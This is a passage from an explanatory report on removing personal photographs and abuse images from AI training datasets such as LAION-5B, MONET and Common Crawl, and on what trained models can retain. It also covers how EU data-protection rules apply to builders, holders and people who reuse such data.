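In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), writes that the organisation complies with removal requests but can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. It leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. The material therefore stays in the archive files. Skrenta adds that the search tools were not designed to confirm removals, so a search that returns "no captures"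 is not evidence of deletion.

Skrenta was responding to an investigation by The Atlantic that had accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the magazine's reporter found many articles in the archive from publishers that had asked for their removal. File timestamps showed no changes to content files since 2016. Skrenta denies lying, but his explanation of the file format is consistent with what the reporter found.

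In April 2026, a trade group wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, urging it to honour removal requests (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). In June, another trade group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. The group's lawyers allege that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026). Skrenta declined to comment on that letter.

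Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data did not know about these requests. A team building a new image dataset can use the list to exclude those websites, and a single entry covers more than 900 news sites. But the list covers website owners, so it wouldn't help the parents in the example unless the preschool had opted out. It also doesn't change any dataset that already exists.

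### Cleaning a derived dataset by comparing versions

Publishing a list of the links removed from a URL table would tell other holders what to delete, but it would also help people find the abuse images. LAION therefore published only the cleaned table, Re-LAION-5B, and left holders of older data to work out which links it had removed.

Let O be the set of rows in the original LAION-5B, N the rows in the new version, and D the rows in a derived dataset. The rows that LAION removed are O \ N, meaning those in O but not in N. The holder of the derived dataset deletes

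D ∩ (O \ N),

which are the removed rows that the derived dataset also contains.

If the whole derived dataset came from LAION-5B, the holder can keep only the rows that are also in N. Doing this to a merged dataset would delete everything from the other sources, so its holder needs either the old LAION table or a reliable source tag for each row.

The holder cannot tell from the comparison which links LAION's partners had flagged, because LAION removed tens of millions of other rows at the same time. The 2,236 flagged links are about one in 29,000 of the 65 million rows missing from the "research" version, and about one in 79,000 of the 176 million missing from the stricter "research-safe" version. The holder can delete all of these rows without opening any links. Publishing the list of deleted rows would still be unwise, because it includes the flagged links.

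The sizes of the two versions are less clear. Subtracting the removed rows from 5.85 billion gives about 5.79 billion for the research version and 5.67 billion for research-safe. LAION gives a single total of 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 150 million fewer than the smaller estimate, and doesn't explain the gap or say which version the total describes. Someone with a copy who finds more missing rows than expected has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

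Both versions also leave out links that Human Rights Watch reported because of children's private information. LAION received 399 of these links and could confirm private information in only some of them, but it removed every matching row. It does not say how many rows it removed. Anyone who runs the comparison also deletes these rows, without having to contact Human Rights Watch. LAION describes removing only matching links, so the same photograph could still be in Re-LAION-5B under another address.

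Holders of a derived dataset can still compare links if its builders replaced the captions but kept the links. If the builders kept only the pictures, holders would have to match image hashes, which could miss resized files. Holders also have to apply for access to Re-LAION-5B by giving their affiliation and agreeing to use it for research.

For a sibling dataset such as COYO-700M, the comparison can find only the rows whose links were also in LAION-5B. It is still worth running because it takes little effort and requires no image downloads, but it does not clean a sibling dataset as thoroughly as it would a subset of LAION-5B.

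### MONET's use of Re-LAION

Aubin and colleagues applied this method to the LAION images in MONET, the merged dataset described earlier. They kept only those that were also in the research-safe version of the English part, which removed 1.29 million images. Very few of these can have been flagged links, because LAION's hash lists matched at most 1,257 links in the English part, about one for every thousand images removed. Most of the others presumably had high NSFW scores.

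Aubin and colleagues describe no such check for COYO or the other sources in their account of the safety filters or in the appendix. The datasheet lists Re-LAION as MONET's measure for removing CSAM, so someone who reads only the datasheet could easily assume that this measure covered the whole dataset.

This gap matters more because the team removed the 1.29 million LAION images before looking for duplicates between sources. Suppose LAION and COYO both had a picture that LAION later withdrew. The first step deleted the LAION copy, so the COYO copy had no duplicate when the team compared the sources, and it stayed. If the team had looked for duplicates first and kept the LAION copy, the Re-LAION step would have removed the picture from MONET.

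We can put a rough limit on how many pictures this affected. The comparison between sources found 1.94 million duplicates by link or perceptual hash, and LAION had at least 46.3 million images in the pool at that point. At most 4.2% of LAION's images therefore had a match in another source. If the same was true of the withdrawn images, the number with a copy elsewhere was at most

1.29 million × 4.2% ≈ 54,000.

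The number left in MONET should be much smaller, because most withdrawn images were probably explicit and the team ran three NSFW classifiers on every source. Removing every image flagged by at least one classifier eliminated another 1.19 million. The team also took a small set of NSFW images, inspected the 100 images most similar to each, and found nothing else harmful.

None of these measures would catch an ordinary photograph of a child. If COYO contained a copy of a picture that Human Rights Watch reported, the picture could still be in MONET, because an NSFW classifier is not designed to flag ordinary photographs. The same applies to Conceptual-12M, which also came from the web.

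Closing the gap would not take much work. Before removing the LAION images, the team computed their perceptual hashes to find duplicates within each source. It could compare the links and hashes of the 1.29 million withdrawn images with the rest of MONET and delete the matches. False matches would remove some harmless images, but the loss would be small in a dataset of over 100 million.

Removing a picture from MONET also means removing what the team made from it. Each row includes up to four new captions, several embeddings, the positions of any faces, and a compressed version of the image for training generators. A decoder can turn that compressed version back into a close copy of the picture, so deleting only the image file would achieve little. The team also hosts a search index that would need updating, though the parents in the example might use it to find the photograph by searching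 for similar images. Even after a deletion, the picture would remain in MONET's older versions.

### Old copies that remain in use

LAION urged everyone with the original LAION-5B to switch to Re-LAION-5B, but it can't make them. It also can't contact them all, because people could download the original without registering. Access to Re-LAION-5B requires registration, which would make it easier to warn users about a later problem.

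LAION says it took down all known accessible copies of LAION-5B and its derivatives in December 2023, but at least one filtered derivative was still on Hugging Face after that. In an undated discussion titled *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, the user mattmdjaga asked whether anyone had checked that derivative for abuse images. A LAION member answered that it had gone through an NSFW filter, but that they did not believe LAION had access to all of NCMEC's hashes. Nothing in the discussion indicates that anyone compared the derivative with a hash list.

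Research published since then also shows that older data is still in use. The team that tested ways of finding children's images downloaded LAION-Face in autumn 2024, long after LAION had withdrawn LAION-400M, the dataset it was drawn from. Two of the 2025 studies described earlier, on people and on ultrasounds, used LAION-400M itself. These projects may have taken their own precautions. Other teams, including those that built MONET and Re-LAION-Caption 19M, have moved to the revised data. These examples don't show what share of users has switched.

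A holder who has downloaded the images has more to remove than one who has only the table. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel concluded that having LAION-5B "populated even in late 2023 implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". "Populated" means that the holder had downloaded the pictures. Deleting rows from the table doesn't delete those pictures. The download program usually packs thousands of images into each archive file, so the holder has to rewrite those files, then deal with backups, resized copies and any subsets that colleagues made.

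### What a trained model can keep

Deleting a picture from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. During training, each picture slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than being stored as a file. Over many rounds, its effect mixes with those of all the other pictures. Usually nobody could recover the picture from the weights, but an image generator sometimes memorises a training picture well enough to reproduce it almost exactly.

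*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), led by Nicholas Carlini, tested whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce images from its training data. The researchers took 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and used the model to generate 500 pictures from each image's caption. An automatic comparison found near-identical copies of 94 training images, or about one in 3,700. Images that occur only once should be memorised far less often, since the researchers chose the images most likely to be memorised. But 94 is a minimum, because other prompts might have produced more copies.

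Pictures with many copies are therefore both the hardest to remove from datasets, because each address must be deleted separately, and the most likely to survive in a model. Thiel raised a similar concern about repeated abuse images, which could reinforce a model's ability to depict particular victims. Thiel did not find that these images drastically changed what models could produce, since a model can also combine separate concepts it has learned, but considered some influence likely.

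Whether a model trained on LAION-5B was trained on a particular image depends on which subset the developer used and when they downloaded it, which is another reason for developers to record both. Many developers use a filtered subset, and some links were already dead when they downloaded it. 404 Media's claim that any model trained on LAION-5B was trained on abusive material is therefore too broad.

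The most effective way to remove a picture's influence is to delete the picture from the training data and retrain the model, according to AI guidance from France's data protection regulator, the CNIL (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026). Retraining is expensive, so the CNIL accepts that a developer may do it periodically and handle several requests at once. The developer must then give users the new version and should encourage them to delete the old one. If the developer trained on a URL table and didn't keep the images, many other pictures will have disappeared by the time it retrains, so the new model will differ by more than the requested deletions.

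Output filters check what a system produces and block certain results, which takes fewer resources than changing the model. The CNIL prefers general rules that stop a system from producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist can change the output in ways that help an outsider work out who is on it. For an image generator, a filter could compare each new picture with embeddings of the removed ones. This can work for an online service, but someone who has downloaded the model's weights can run them without the filter.

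Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It could cost much less than retraining, but it is hard to verify, because a model that no longer reproduces a picture for the prompts tested might still do so for others. Automatic tests can also mislead. For example, a nudity detector that misses explicit images could make unlearning look more successful than it was. The CNIL describes the research as promising but names retraining and filters as the two main options for now. It also warns developers that if the techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

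### The duty to pass a removal on

Under Article 17 of the EU's GDPR, an organisation that has to erase personal data it made public must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links to it and copies of it erased. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. People can also ask who the recipients are, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

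Neither duty guarantees that the copies will be deleted. What counts as reasonable depends partly on cost and available technology, and the builders of a freely downloadable table may not know who has it. In the example, they could post a notice and release a new version, but they couldn't contact someone who had downloaded the table anonymously three years earlier.

The CNIL recommends planning for deletions before releasing a dataset. Builders can log downloads or provide the data through an interface that lets them notify users. They can also announce new versions and use the licence to require users to apply later deletions to their copies. This requirement would be especially useful for merged datasets, because the builders of LAION-5B, for instance, may have no direct contact with people who received its images through MONET. But a licence can get lost when someone reposts a dataset,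 as happened with many models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

Builders can also refuse a request if they can show that they cannot identify the person in the data. The parents can then supply more information, such as the photograph itself or its web address. The CNIL does not require builders to keep every link for this purpose, but a dataset that has kept its links is much easier to search. A request should therefore include the image, every known web address for it and the original caption.

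These rights extend to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge each model case by case. A generator that reproduces a recognisable photograph of a private person would have difficulty meeting the test.

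The right to erasure has limits even when a model isn't anonymous. The CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. In one of its examples, a developer can in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a large language model that accurately describes their public role, because retraining would cost too much. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must propose a solution. A named child's photograph seems closer to the insurance case, particularly if the model can reproduce it.

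Regulators can also act without a request. Velli (2024) notes that the Board's opinion covers action with or without one when someone has processed data unlawfully. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed* (2024) lists measures ranging from a fine or a temporary restriction to erasing part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure has to be proportionate, and a regulator can consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A regulator is therefore unlikely to order a whole model erased over one private photograph among billions, but might do so if the dataset contained a large amount of unlawfully processed data.

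### What reusers answer for

People who download a public dataset are responsible for what they do with their own copies, according to the guidance on reuse in *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) from the French regulator CNIL. They must have a legal basis, inform people about the use and let them exercise their rights, even if the original builders were outside the reach of EU law. The main responsibility for publishing a dataset lies with whoever put it online. Reusers do not have to investigate every possible breach, and a minor fault in how the builders collected the data doesn't automatically make reuse unlawful.

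Reusers also must not use a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one made from a data leak. The CNIL recommends checking that the dataset's description names its sources, that no court or regulator has ordered the data's deletion, and that there is no obvious doubt about its legality. If the dataset contains sensitive information, such as health data, reusers should check further. Under French law, someone who downloads or reuses a manifestly unlawful dataset may commit the crime of concealment.

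The guidance does not mention LAION-5B, but a team that starts using an uncleaned copy today would find it hard to argue that it had no reason for doubt, given the publicity in 2023 and LAION's request that people delete or clean their copies. A team that used the dataset in 2022 and never heard about the problem has a better excuse for its earlier work, but not for keeping the images once it knows. For CSAM, the team also has to consider criminal laws on possession, which apply whether or not anyone pictured has asked for the images to be removed.

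A company that only uses someone else's model has less to do, but it should still ask where the training data came from. According to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Board's opinion also deals with how unlawful processing during development affects a model's later use. The company can ask which version of the dataset the developer trained on and whether the developer has retrained the model since that version's builders last removed anything. If the developer cleaned the dataset but kept offering the old model, the company is still using a model trained on the deleted material.
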